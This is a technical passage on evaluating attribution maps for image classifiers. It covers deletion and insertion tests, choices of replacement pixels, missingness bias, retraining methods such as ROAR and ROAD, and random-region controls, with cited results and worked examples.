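The first step of the deletion test, taken alone, would suggest that the map had picked out something unimportant. The full test removes the second cow only after half of the image has gone, and the deletion AUC is 0.715. No ranking of the two halves could have done better, even though the score looks bad. Dabkowski and Gal's seals are a real case of this, since one face was enough for the classifier's answer but all of the faces had to be removed to destroy it.

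The insertion test has the opposite weakness. If the classifier needs both the head and the grass, inserting the head alone does not raise the class score, so the head looks useless.

In *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) argue that when several patches carry similar evidence in a vision transformer, removing one of them understates its importance. They also argue that a single patch shown in an otherwise blurred image can't contribute as it did in the full scene. These criticisms apply most directly to methods that test one patch at a time. They apply less to a cumulative curve, because the test eventually removes or restores patches in combination.

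The deletion test does little to separate good maps from bad ones when the classifier stays confident as pixels are removed. *GRAPE* (2026), which describes a system of the same name for diagnosing tuberculosis from chest X-rays, reports deletion AUCs above 0.92 on 200 images with active disease, so the classifier stayed confident through nearly the whole test. The paper attributes this to the network's use of texture all over the image, and treats the insertion curve as more informative than the deletion curve.

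### Most relevant first or least relevant first

The tester can also remove pixels from the bottom of the ranking upwards. The output should then stay high for as long as possible, so a high deletion AUC is good. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses both directions, since deleting from the top checks whether the high-ranked pixels are important and deleting from the bottom checks whether the low-ranked ones are unimportant.

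The right-hand column of the four-patch table is a deletion test of this second kind. Read from the bottom up, it gives 0.10 for the blank image, 0.30 for the head alone, 0.60 for the head and flank, then 0.85 and 0.90. Those are the values of an insertion test in the map's own order, with the same AUC of 0.5625. This is no coincidence: inserting the best $k$ patches out of $d$ produces the same image as deleting the worst $d-k$, so

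$$\text{insertion}_{\text{best first}}(k) = \text{deletion}_{\text{worst first}}(d-k)$$

The curves are mirror images only if both tests use the same replacement and continue until the image is blank. Petsiuk and colleagues use different replacements, black in one test and blur in the other. Gevaert and colleagues stop their tests after 15% of the pixels, as Samek and colleagues did, to keep the images reasonably close to real photographs.

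The deletion and insertion tests both start with the highest-ranked pixels, so neither is the other run in reverse. Deletion produces images that lack those pixels, while insertion produces images that contain little else. The tests therefore provide separate evidence even when they use the same replacement image.

### What the tester measures, and how much of the image goes

Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability of the predicted class, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. Tracking the logit of "cow" instead removes this dependence and shows changes that barely affect the probability. If the cow logit falls from 12 to 9 while the logit of the only other class stays at 3, the probability of "cow" falls only from 99.99% to 99.75%.

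Gevaert and colleagues use logits, and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) does too. The latter runs each deletion test once with black and once with blur, on the grounds that agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either result alone. Neither the probability nor the logit is the correct choice in general. A doctor who wants to know why a system preferred one diagnosis to another probably needs the probability, because it also depends on the scores of the other diagnoses.

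Gevaert and colleagues also suggest counting how many pixels must be removed before the predicted label changes. The label can change even when the original class's logit barely falls, because another class's logit has risen. A test that tracks only the original class's logit would miss this.

Another variant measures accuracy over a whole dataset. The tester removes, for example, the top 10% of pixels from every image and counts how many images the classifier still labels correctly, then repeats this at 20% and so on. The classifier is either right or wrong about a single image, so the curve is meaningful only for a large collection. Schinagl and colleagues use this version alongside the ordinary one, again starting from each end of the ranking in turn.

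All of these tests produce a curve. Another kind takes less computation because it uses a single masked image. The average drop, for example, scales the map's scores to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by them, which darkens pixels with low scores. It then measures the percentage by which the classifier's output falls. A companion measure gives the percentage of images in which the output rises. For Grad-CAM on the ConvNeXt network, Schinagl and colleagues report an average drop of 41.5% and a rise in 5.4% of images.

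Unlike the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, the average drop depends on their values, so it changes with how far the red extends. Unhelpfully, a map that is bright red everywhere leaves the photograph untouched and gets a perfect drop of zero. Using a single fixed region also doesn't test the order inside it, so a tiny decisive patch isn't distinguished from the useless grass around it.

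### Scores from 2018 and 2026

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three older methods on the ImageNet validation set. RISE used 4,000 random masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. It made each mask by enlarging a 7 by 7 grid rather than switching single pixels on and off, because changes that small can cause large swings in a classifier's output.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
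|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE had the best score in all four columns, but its lead over Grad-CAM on deletion was only about 0.01 to 0.02. It also needs thousands of runs, while Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and one backward pass. RISE may have had an advantage because it builds its map by blacking out parts of the image and recording the probability, which is close to what the deletion test does.

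RISE had mixed results on the pointing game, a different kind of test that counts how often the highest point of a map lands inside a box that a person drew around the object. With ResNet50 on the PASCAL VOC photographs, class activation mapping hit the box 90.6% of the time and RISE 88.9%. With VGG16, RISE hit it 87.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the best of the older methods in the comparison.

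The RISE table is now mostly of historical interest. Schinagl and colleagues tested newer methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the scores over black, grey and blurred replacements. The figures below are for the predicted class on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. AHA is their own method, a separate network they trained to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores.

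| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 0.378 | 0.543 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.334 | 0.589 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.316 | 0.601 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 |
| AHA | 0.174 | 0.591 |
| AHA, adjusted to each image | 0.158 | 0.608 |

HiResCAM got the same scores as Grad-CAM, as expected for a network that averages each of its last feature maps before classifying. Grad-CAM had the best insertion score in the comparison, better even than a method trained on that measure, but AHA had a far lower deletion score.

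Grad-CAM did much worse on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Its deletion AUC of 0.286 and insertion AUC of 0.498 were the worst of the ten results that Schinagl and colleagues list. Izadi and colleagues, however, tested it on a larger transformer, ViT-L/16, where it scored 0.490 for deletion and 0.704 for insertion. Both papers subtract deletion from insertion to get a single figure, and by that measure Grad-CAM came third out of ten on ViT-L/16.

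The two papers' results conflict even more for a method called MDA, which searches for the best order of patches in each image. Schinagl and colleagues give it a difference of 0.456, more than twice Grad-CAM's 0.212. Izadi and colleagues give it 0.051, against 0.214 for Grad-CAM. The networks, the replacement images and perhaps the implementations differ. The published figures don't show which of these matters most, so a method's rank in one paper is weak evidence of its rank on another network.

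Raw scores are even harder to compare across studies. Grad-CAM's deletion AUC was 0.123 on ResNet50 in 2018 and 0.490 on ViT-L/16 in 2026. The difference probably has more to do with the networks than with the maps, because a classifier that can still recognise a cow with half of the picture missing will have a high deletion AUC whatever order the pixels are deleted in.

### Sharp maps and spread-out maps

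The ConvNeXt scores fit a pattern that Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) describe in *Making Sense of Dependence*. Maps that sharply pick out a few decisive places score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion. In a deletion test the output starts high, so the quickest way to a low AUC is to remove the decisive patch first. Later deletions make little difference because the output has already collapsed. In an insertion test the decisive patch alone may not be enough. A spread-out map then reveals the surrounding parts of the cow, and this secondary evidence raises the curve.

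Novello and colleagues looked into this because their own method, HSIC, had mixed results against RISE. HSIC blacks out random selections of patches and measures how strongly the output depends on each patch. On ResNet50, it beat RISE on deletion (0.105 against 0.114) but lost on insertion (0.481 against 0.554). RISE's maps are visibly more spread out than HSIC's.

They tested the explanation by changing the size of HSIC's grid on MobileNetV2, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and averaging over 27 runs. A finer grid makes a sharper map. Going from 6 by 6 cells to 10 by 10 improved the deletion AUC from 0.097 to 0.090 and worsened the insertion AUC from 0.402 to 0.340. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the gain on deletion is small. Insertion might also have worsened because a finer grid has more patches to estimate, which may make the ranking noisier.

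SmoothGrad, which scores each pixel separately, shows the clearest contrast in their results. On MobileNetV2 it had the lowest deletion AUC of all the methods (0.088) but also one of the lowest insertion AUCs (0.246). Grad-CAM++, which highlights coarse blobs, scored 0.106 and 0.387. The sharpness of SmoothGrad's maps may not fully explain these scores. Blacking out scattered pixels leaves a speckled image, which can disrupt a classifier's prediction even when most of the object is still visible. Dabkowski and Gal made a mask so faint that people could barely see its effect, yet it stopped a classifier from recognising a tabby cat. A pixel-level map can therefore do well on deletion partly because removing its pixels damages the picture, while restoring scattered pixels in an insertion test gives the classifier little help.

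Deletion and insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so "sharp" and "spread out" have to refer to the ranking. Raising the contrast of a Grad-CAM map makes it look crisper but changes neither score. All-or-nothing masks are a special case because every pixel outside the mask has the same value, which leaves those pixels unranked. In work on video classifiers, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) argue in *Disentangling Where and When* that insertion favours larger masks of this kind only because they contain more pixels. The effect does not take the same form in maps with continuous values, such as Grad-CAM's.

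The pattern has exceptions. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) presents a method whose maps emphasise edges and small details, and it beat the smoother CAM maps on both tests. On a set of bird photographs, its deletion AUC was 0.164, against 0.409 for the best competing method. In Izadi and colleagues' results for the transformer DeiT3, Grad-CAM's deletion score was second-best, narrowly behind the best, but its insertion score was only seventh out of ten, the reverse of the pattern.

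Researchers also tend to trust the test on which their own method does well. Novello and colleagues prefer deletion. Vasu and colleagues, whose masks are about five times smaller than their strongest rival's, attribute their weaker insertion scores to a flaw in the measure. *GRAPE*, whose more diffuse maps had a deletion AUC 3.1 percentage points worse than the alternative, relies on insertion. Novello and colleagues do have a good argument for deletion. The first steps of a deletion test, which decide most of the score, use images that are still close to the original photograph, whereas their insertion test starts from a black rectangle. This argument is weaker when insertion starts from a blurred copy.

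For Grad-CAM, a high insertion score shows that the highest-ranked pixels soon provide enough evidence for the classifier's answer, not that the classifier needed everything in the red area of the map. The deletion score is a better check on that, but Grad-CAM's coarse grid worsens it. Interpolation ranks pixels by their distance from the centre of a strong cell, so a band of grass next to the cow's head can be deleted before the far side of the head. The deletion curve then falls more slowly than it would with a more precise map, even if Grad-CAM has found the right part of the photograph.

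## What is put in place of the removed pixels

A deletion test has to replace the removed pixels with something, such as black, grey, noise or a blurred copy of the photograph, because a convolutional network needs a number for every pixel. Papers call this filling the replacement image or the baseline. Filling in the pixels makes the result ambiguous. If the probability of "cow" falls when a black patch covers the cow's head, the classifier may have lost evidence it relied on. But the patched photograph is also out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may give an odd answer for that reason alone.

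Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of a photograph of a flatworm, leaving scattered black squares that look a bit like a crossword. ResNet-50 changed its answer to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on whether they had removed the most important patches, the least important or a random selection.

The choice of filling can greatly change the result. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, took small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and removed the 10% of pixels that one attribution method ranked highest. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 85% to 44% when they filled the gaps with the average colour, to 68% when they interpolated from neighbouring pixels, and to 75% when they used a generative network. The classifier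 and the pixel ranking were the same each time. None of the three figures is obviously right, since the average colour may itself have caused errors and the generative network may have restored some of the evidence.

### Eleven replacement images

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how far the choice affects the ranking of attribution methods. They ran the deletion test on a ResNet-50 with over 15 methods and more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated it with different replacements. Their full list has eleven:

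- a single colour: black, a random colour, the average colour of the dataset, its median colour, or the average colour of the photograph itself
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the removed pixels in shuffled order, either across the whole image or within a small area
- a version of the photograph with scrambled frequencies, in either their strength (magnitude) or their position (phase)

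The ranking of methods under deletion changed so much with the choice of replacement pixels that a researcher could use that choice to favour a particular method. Rankings under insertion changed much less, which might be a reason to prefer insertion.

Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is misleading. At each step of both tests, they measured how unusual the image was for the network, using the distance between the network's internal features for that image and for the nearest training image. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from a few early steps, when the image was still close to a normal photograph. In the insertion test, 80% came from out-of-distribution images.

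The insertion test starts with an image made entirely of the replacement, so the highest-scoring map is the one that gives the network a normal-looking image in the fewest steps. Much the same maps may do this whether the starting image is black or full of noise. The ranking would then stay stable without showing which pixels the network used on the real photograph. This explanation is inferred from where the score accrues, and Picard and colleagues did not test it separately. If it is right, coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's, which restore a whole area at a time, should score higher than maps that restore scattered pixels.

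With a vision transformer and nine replacements for the removed pixels, deletion rankings were as unstable as before, and insertion rankings depended more on the choice of replacement than they had with the ResNet.

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't remove the effect of the replacement either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, arguing that it cancels the bias from altering the images. But when Picard and colleagues calculated it for twelve methods and ten replacements, the ranking of the methods still changed with the replacement.

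### The same disagreement with two pixels

The replacement would matter even if no image ever looked strange to the classifier. Picard and colleagues show this with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Take a model with two pixels:

$$f(x) = 1\cdot x_1 + 3\cdot x_2, \qquad x_1 = 0.9,\; x_2 = 0.2$$

Suppose a model has two pixels as input, with values 0.9 and 0.2, and it multiplies them by weights of 1 and 3 and adds the results. The output is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. The plain gradient scores each pixel by its weight, so it ranks pixel 2 first. The gradient times the input scores each pixel by its contribution to the output, 0.9 or 0.6, so it ranks pixel 1 first.

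Replacing a pixel with black, which has the value 0, lowers the output to 0.6 for pixel 1 but only to 0.9 for pixel 2. Another method subtracts a random number between 0 and 1, on average 0.5, from each removed pixel. This lowers the output by an average of 1 × 0.5 for pixel 1 and 3 × 0.5 for pixel 2. Removing both pixels gives the same output in either order, so the output after the first removal determines the score.

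| First pixel removed | Map that ranks it first | Output with black | Average output with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | gradient times input | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Pixel 2 | plain gradient | 0.9 | 0.0 |

A low output is good in a deletion test, so gradient times input wins with black and the plain gradient wins with noise. The same thing happens with any number of pixels $d$. If $u_i$ is the pixel removed at step $i$, and $\ell_{u_i}$ is the amount by which its removal lowers the output, the outputs after each step add up to

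$$d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,\ell_{u_i}$$

The multiplier $(d-i+1)$ is largest at the first step, so the best order removes the pixel with the largest loss first. The loss is the pixel's weight times its value if it is replaced with black, and half its weight, regardless of its value, if it is replaced with noise.

Picard and colleagues add the noise instead of subtracting it. Adding it would raise the output wherever a weight is positive, so reversing the gradient's ranking would give the lowest score. Their stated result, that the plain gradient is optimal, holds when the noise is subtracted. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE rank the pixels in the same order as gradient times input, and SmoothGrad ranks them in the same order as the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues find that the same methods do best on insertion.

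A linear model applies the same rule to every image, so its results can't disagree because an altered image looks strange. They disagree because one replacement measures how much the output would change if the pixel were black, and the other measures how much it would change if the pixel were somewhat darker. Making the altered images look more natural therefore can't remove all of the disagreement.

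### What a good replacement would have to do

Picard and colleagues say a replacement should remove the information in the pixels it covers, which they measure by the fall in the logits, and keep the image in distribution. None of the existing replacements they tested did both. Those that removed information efficiently also pushed the image far from the training data.

They also tested a ResNet-50 on images that consisted only of the replacement. If such an image contained no evidence for any class, all the logits should be nearly equal. For most of the eight replacements in this check, the network confidently predicted some class. A plain grey rectangle can contain evidence for a classifier even though it looks empty to a person.

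Their own replacement is an image designed for the network under test. They search for an image that makes every input to the network's last layer zero, so that the logits come only from that layer's constant terms:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its penultimate layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns a set of frequencies into an image. The search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$ of the frequencies and keeps their strengths $r$ fixed at the dataset average, so the result stays closer to the statistics of real photographs. The image looks very different from one network to another.

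This replacement gave a better trade-off than the existing ones, although its success on the first requirement is partly built in, since the search aims for features that carry no evidence. The search also doesn't guarantee that a piece of the resulting image will carry no evidence when pasted over a cow's head, where it creates new edges and is surrounded by a real field. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. A better trade-off also doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of maps is more accurate.

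### Convolutional networks and transformers

Jain and colleagues use the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the fill rather than by the missing content. They removed patches 16 pixels wide from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. When they blacked out half of each photograph at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least important patches first. Filling the gaps with grey or random colours gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove all the evidence, since people could still roughly recognise the subject of a completely blurred photograph.

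A vision transformer lets the tester remove patches of an image without putting anything in their place. It converts each patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the tester can drop the tokens for the removed patches. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, ViT-S, its answers stayed spread over the classes, and when an answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. Blacking out the patches caused more bias in ViT-S than dropping them, but much less than blacking out patches caused in the ResNet.

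The bias can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues ran one on ResNet-50, ranking the patches in four ways: by LIME's maps for that network, for a second ResNet-50 and for the transformer, and at random. All four rankings changed the network's predictions at about the same rate. When the test was run on the transformer with dropped tokens, the transformer's own map changed predictions fastest and the random ranking had little effect.

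*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias, but Jain and colleagues' results support only a large reduction. Retraining ViT-S with half of its tokens missing hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests that it already coped well with missing patches. However, if the region to remove cuts through a patch, the tester has to drop the whole token and so removes more than the map marked.

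Blacking out pixels can still distort a transformer's predictions. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained ViT-B16, a larger transformer, on medical images. The model correctly classified one brain scan as showing a tumour, but classified it as "healthy" when they masked irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Predictions across the dataset also shifted towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

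They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier gives each answer before and after masking:

$$\sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of unaltered images that get answer $c$ and $q_c$ is the share of masked ones. If masking raises the share of "healthy" from 50% to 90% in a two-class problem, the bias is 0.37. The measure misses errors that cancel out, so it would be zero if masking turned equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans into each other.

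Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a linear adjustment to the logits, fitted so that the network's prediction on a masked image matches its prediction on the original. This takes little compute and doesn't change the network. It works better with a separate adjustment for each fraction of the image removed. But some of the random masks will cover the tumour, and the adjustment is still fitted to predict "tumour" in those cases, so it may hide some real losses of evidence as well as correcting the bias.

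### Retraining on altered images

ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain, trains a new classifier on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. The tester removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, say the top 30%, from every training and test image and fills the gaps with a fixed colour. The tester then trains the new classifier on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour, because it means that the removed pixels were the ones that carried information about the class. The tester has to repeat the whole procedure for every other fraction and every other method.

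Retraining takes a lot of computing. Rong and colleagues needed 3,903 seconds to test one attribution method on CIFAR-10 with retraining, and 18 seconds without it. A variant called Eval-X saves time by training a single stand-in classifier on images with half of their pixels masked at random.

The more basic objection is that the score describes a different classifier from the one the map explains. Suppose the original classifier recognised cows only by their heads, and the map correctly marks the heads. With every head removed, the new classifier can learn to recognise cows by their flanks or by the grass, so its accuracy stays high. The map then gets a bad score even though it was correct about the original classifier.

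Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, add that ROAR often fails to distinguish between two maps. If either of two pixels is enough to separate the classes, accuracy falls only after both are removed, so a map that ranks them in the wrong order scores the same as one that ranks them correctly. Their alternative subtracts the map from the photograph and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make the result more like a natural image, but it still requires retraining. Blurring a map can also improve its ROAR score.

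### How the outline gives away the class

If a map marks a cow and the tester fills the marked pixels with grey, the photograph contains a cow-shaped grey patch. A classifier retrained on such photographs can learn to label that shape "cow" even though none of the animal's pixels remain.

Rong and colleagues tested how much the outlines reveal by training a classifier on the masks alone. These are black-and-white images that show only which pixels the test would remove. The classifier reached almost 80% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, compared with about 85% for a classifier given the full photographs.

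They describe the leak in terms of mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ and the filled-in image $x'$,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class in the filled-in image, which determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to measure. The second is the information in the outline, and the third is the information the outline would add once the filled-in image is known. With a fixed colour, the outline is so visible that a small network could pick out the filled pixels almost without error. The third term is therefore close to zero and doesn't cancel the second, so the class information in the outline leaks into the measurement.

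ROAR can therefore penalise a map for following the object closely. In Rong and colleagues' results for one method, the retrained classifier was 75% accurate with the top 10% of pixels removed, 75% with half removed and 65% with 90% removed. Interpolating from neighbouring pixels, which makes the outline harder to see, lowered these figures only to 70%, 68% and 60%. Either the outline accounts for only a small part of the remaining accuracy, or interpolation leaves some of the outline readable.

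The original classifier may already respond to a cow-shaped hole, even though an ordinary deletion test doesn't train it to read outlines. Rong and colleagues' experiment with masks doesn't show how strong this effect is. The effect is a particular concern when the tester removes a whole segment, because a segment follows an object's outline much more closely than a Grad-CAM blob does.

### Filling the gap from its surroundings

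Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), does not retrain the classifier and makes the filled pixels harder to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that the filled pixels aren't noticeably smooth.

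Filling in the removed pixels by interpolation gave much more consistent results than using a fixed colour. Eight attribution methods were ranked twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.58 with interpolation. With interpolation, retraining the classifier also no longer made much difference. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 for a fixed colour. ROAD, the test that uses interpolation, took 33 seconds per method.

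The improvement was less clear on Food-101, a collection of larger photographs. Interpolation made the two removal orders agree better when the classifier was retrained, but slightly worse when it was not, as in ROAD. All eight methods also produce fine, pixel-level maps. Removing pixels according to a Grad-CAM map, by contrast, can take out a third of the picture in one piece, and averaging inwards from the edges would fill that hole with a blur that no longer resembles a photograph.

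The name of the test isn't enough to tell which filling a study used. Kim and colleagues report ROAD scores to guard against information leaking through the outline of the removed pixels, but they ran the test "using a fixed imputer". If that means they filled the pixels with a fixed colour, the outline that ROAD was meant to hide is visible again.

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with realistic content. Picard and colleagues argue against this with the example of the classifier that relied on snow in the background. If the map correctly marks the snow, the snow is removed, but the generator fills the gaps around the dog with more snow. The classifier's answer doesn't change, so a correct map fails the test. Two different masks can also produce nearly the same inpainted photograph, and so the same score. Rong and colleagues found that their generative network gave a dog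 new markings, produced artefacts when most of the pixels were missing, and took a lot of computation to train.

In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) mask between 10% and 50% of the photograph and have Stable Diffusion fill the area with the classifier's second choice of class, so that it doesn't repaint the same object. A map scores only if the classifier switches to that class, and a switch to any other class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count. They also check that the new evidence lies in the repainted area or in places that already supported the second class.

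On ResNet-50, this method separated real maps from random ones by 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for blur and 0.26 for plain deletion. The gain over blur was modest, and a vision transformer showed no clear gain. The method is also slow, and Stable Diffusion could generate only 661 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes well enough for ResNet-50 to recognise them at least half the time.

The test also measures something different from deletion. If painting a horse over a cow changes the classifier's output to "horse", the painting has added evidence for a horse as well as removing evidence for a cow. Cohen and colleagues showed pairs of maps to 22 people, who mostly preferred the ones that the inpainting test ranked highest. That shows what people find convincing but doesn't establish what the classifier used.

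### Changing every pixel by one step

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, replace nothing at all. They start with an adversarial image, a copy with changes too small to see that are chosen to mislead the classifier:

$$X^* = X + \frac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial X}\right)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's error and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Each colour value moves up or down by one step out of 255, in the direction that increases the error. The test then restores the original pixels in the map's order and calculates the area under the probability curve. A high value is good.

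They compared this with ordinary deletion and insertion on five convolutional networks and three datasets, and included a map of random numbers as a check. Averaged over the fifteen combinations of network and dataset, the random map had a slightly better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better). The gap is tiny next to the variation between combinations, but a working test should have put Grad-CAM well ahead. Deletion ranked the random map last in only two of the fifteen combinations, while the adversarial test did so in all of them. The probability rose or held steady at 97% of steps in the adversarial test, compared with about 65% for the analogous measure in the other tests.

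The images stay very close to real photographs, but the test may favour maps that show where a tiny change most affects the output. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient are both maps of this kind, and they came first and second on all three datasets. The adversarial image is itself made of tiny changes calculated from a gradient. A patch of fur can matter a great deal to the classifier's answer and still score nothing on this test if changing its brightness by one step doesn't affect the output. Nieradzik and colleagues got the same ranking with a stronger attack, but that attack also uses gradients.

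Cohen and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about SmoothGrad. On convolutional networks, it ranked first with the usual replacements, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranked first with inpainting. They suspect that SmoothGrad does well because removing scattered pixels produces strange images. Their test removes patches 16 pixels wide, which probably suits coarse maps. So two remedies for the same problem rank different maps first, and the maps that score best under each remedy resemble the way it alters the image.

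### Averaging over replacements and reporting the result

Another option is to run the test with several replacements and average the scores, as Schinagl and colleagues did with black, grey and blur. This makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice but takes more runs. Averaging can't remove a bias that the replacements share, and Jain and colleagues found nearly the same bias with black, grey and random colours. It also hides any change in the ranking from one replacement to another, so the separate scores are more useful.

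A report of a deletion score should describe the replacement exactly, including the width of any blur. "Zero" means black for raw pixel values, but it means the average colour if the dataset's mean has been subtracted, as it usually is. The report should also give the classifier's predicted class and confidence for an image made entirely of the replacement. If the classifier is confident about this supposedly blank image, the end of the deletion curve partly reflects the replacement.

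A report of the test should give the score alongside the score from at least one other kind of replacement, such as blur as well as black, and the score for a random pixel order with the same replacement. It should also state whether the test tracked the probability or the logit, how many pixels it removed at a time, whether they were single pixels or patches, and how much of the image it removed in total. If the tester left out images because an adversarial attack failed or a generator couldn't draw the class, the report should say how many. If the test involved retraining, the report should state that the score belongs to the retrained classifier.

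## Random pixels, blocks and crops as controls

Suppose a Grad-CAM map highlights a fifth of a photograph, and covering that fifth lowers the probability of "cow" from 0.95 to 0.30. Covering any other fifth might have lowered it just as much. A random control checks this by repeating the test on regions of the same size, chosen without looking at the map. If covering random regions lowers the probability to 0.35 on average, we have learned almost nothing from the map. If the probability stays at 0.90, the highlighted region matters far more to the classifier than most.

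The answer depends a lot on what kind of random region the tester uses, and many papers give this very little thought.

### What the control has to match

Ideally, the random regions resemble the highlighted one in every way except that they are chosen without using the model. Area is the easiest property to match. If the map marks 20% of the photograph, each random region should also cover 20%. This has to be set deliberately in a test that masks one fixed region. A full deletion curve matches area automatically, because the map's order and the random order remove the same number of pixels at each step.

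The number and shape of the pieces also matter. One hole 60 pixels wide and 400 scattered holes 3 pixels wide remove the same number of pixels, but the large hole can hide a cow's head, while the small ones leave it visible. A simple way to match both number and shape is to shift or mirror the map's own mask, or to use the mask from another photograph.

Photographers usually put their subject near the middle, so deleting pixels there lowers the classifier's score more than deleting pixels in a corner. If the random regions are drawn from the whole frame, a map can beat them just by highlighting the centre. Borrowed masks also help with this, since they tend to fall where masks usually do.

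The replacement image has to be the same for the map and the control, down to the width of any blur.

Finally, the tester needs many random draws, because a single random region may land on the cow's head or on the sky. If $m$ random regions are tested and $b$ of them lower the probability at least as much as the highlighted region does, the p-value for that photograph is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}$$

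If three of 99 random draws do at least as well as the map, $p$ is 0.04. With only one draw, $p$ can't fall below 0.5, however good the map is.

### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) measured how much the shape of the removed region matters. They used CUB-200, photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and followed the ROAR procedure, which trains a new classifier on the altered images. One control removed pixels scattered at random, and the other removed a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained classifier.

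| Share of the photograph removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 0.756 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.677 | 0.620 |
| One rectangle | 0.659 | 0.438 | 0.282 | 0.171 | 0.053 |

Neither control uses any information about a model, yet with 50% of pixels removed, accuracy is 0.710 for scattered pixels and 0.282 for the rectangle. Low accuracy counts as success in ROAR, so the rectangle looks like a far better "explanation" than the scattered pixels. The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar. Even with 90% of pixels removed at random, the rest still roughly show the whole bird, and a classifier can learn to recognise it, whereas a rectangle removes entire parts of the bird.

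Position also affects the 50% result. A rectangle that covers half of a photograph must be at least half as wide and half as tall as the photograph, so it always covers the centre, where the bird usually is. Scattered removal deletes only half of the pixels there. The gap at 10% is much smaller, but it is better evidence for the effect of shape alone, because a rectangle of that size can miss the bird altogether.

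Without retraining, scattered pixels can be the more damaging control. Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, ran the ordinary deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two controls, a map of random scores and a smooth blob that was brightest at the centre of the frame and the same for every photograph. On VGG16, the random map had a deletion AUC of 0.090 and the blob 0.169. Lower is better on deletion, so the random map did better, even though the blob removes the middle of the photograph first and should reach the object sooner. On insertion, where higher is better, the blob did much better, with 0.507 against 0.239.

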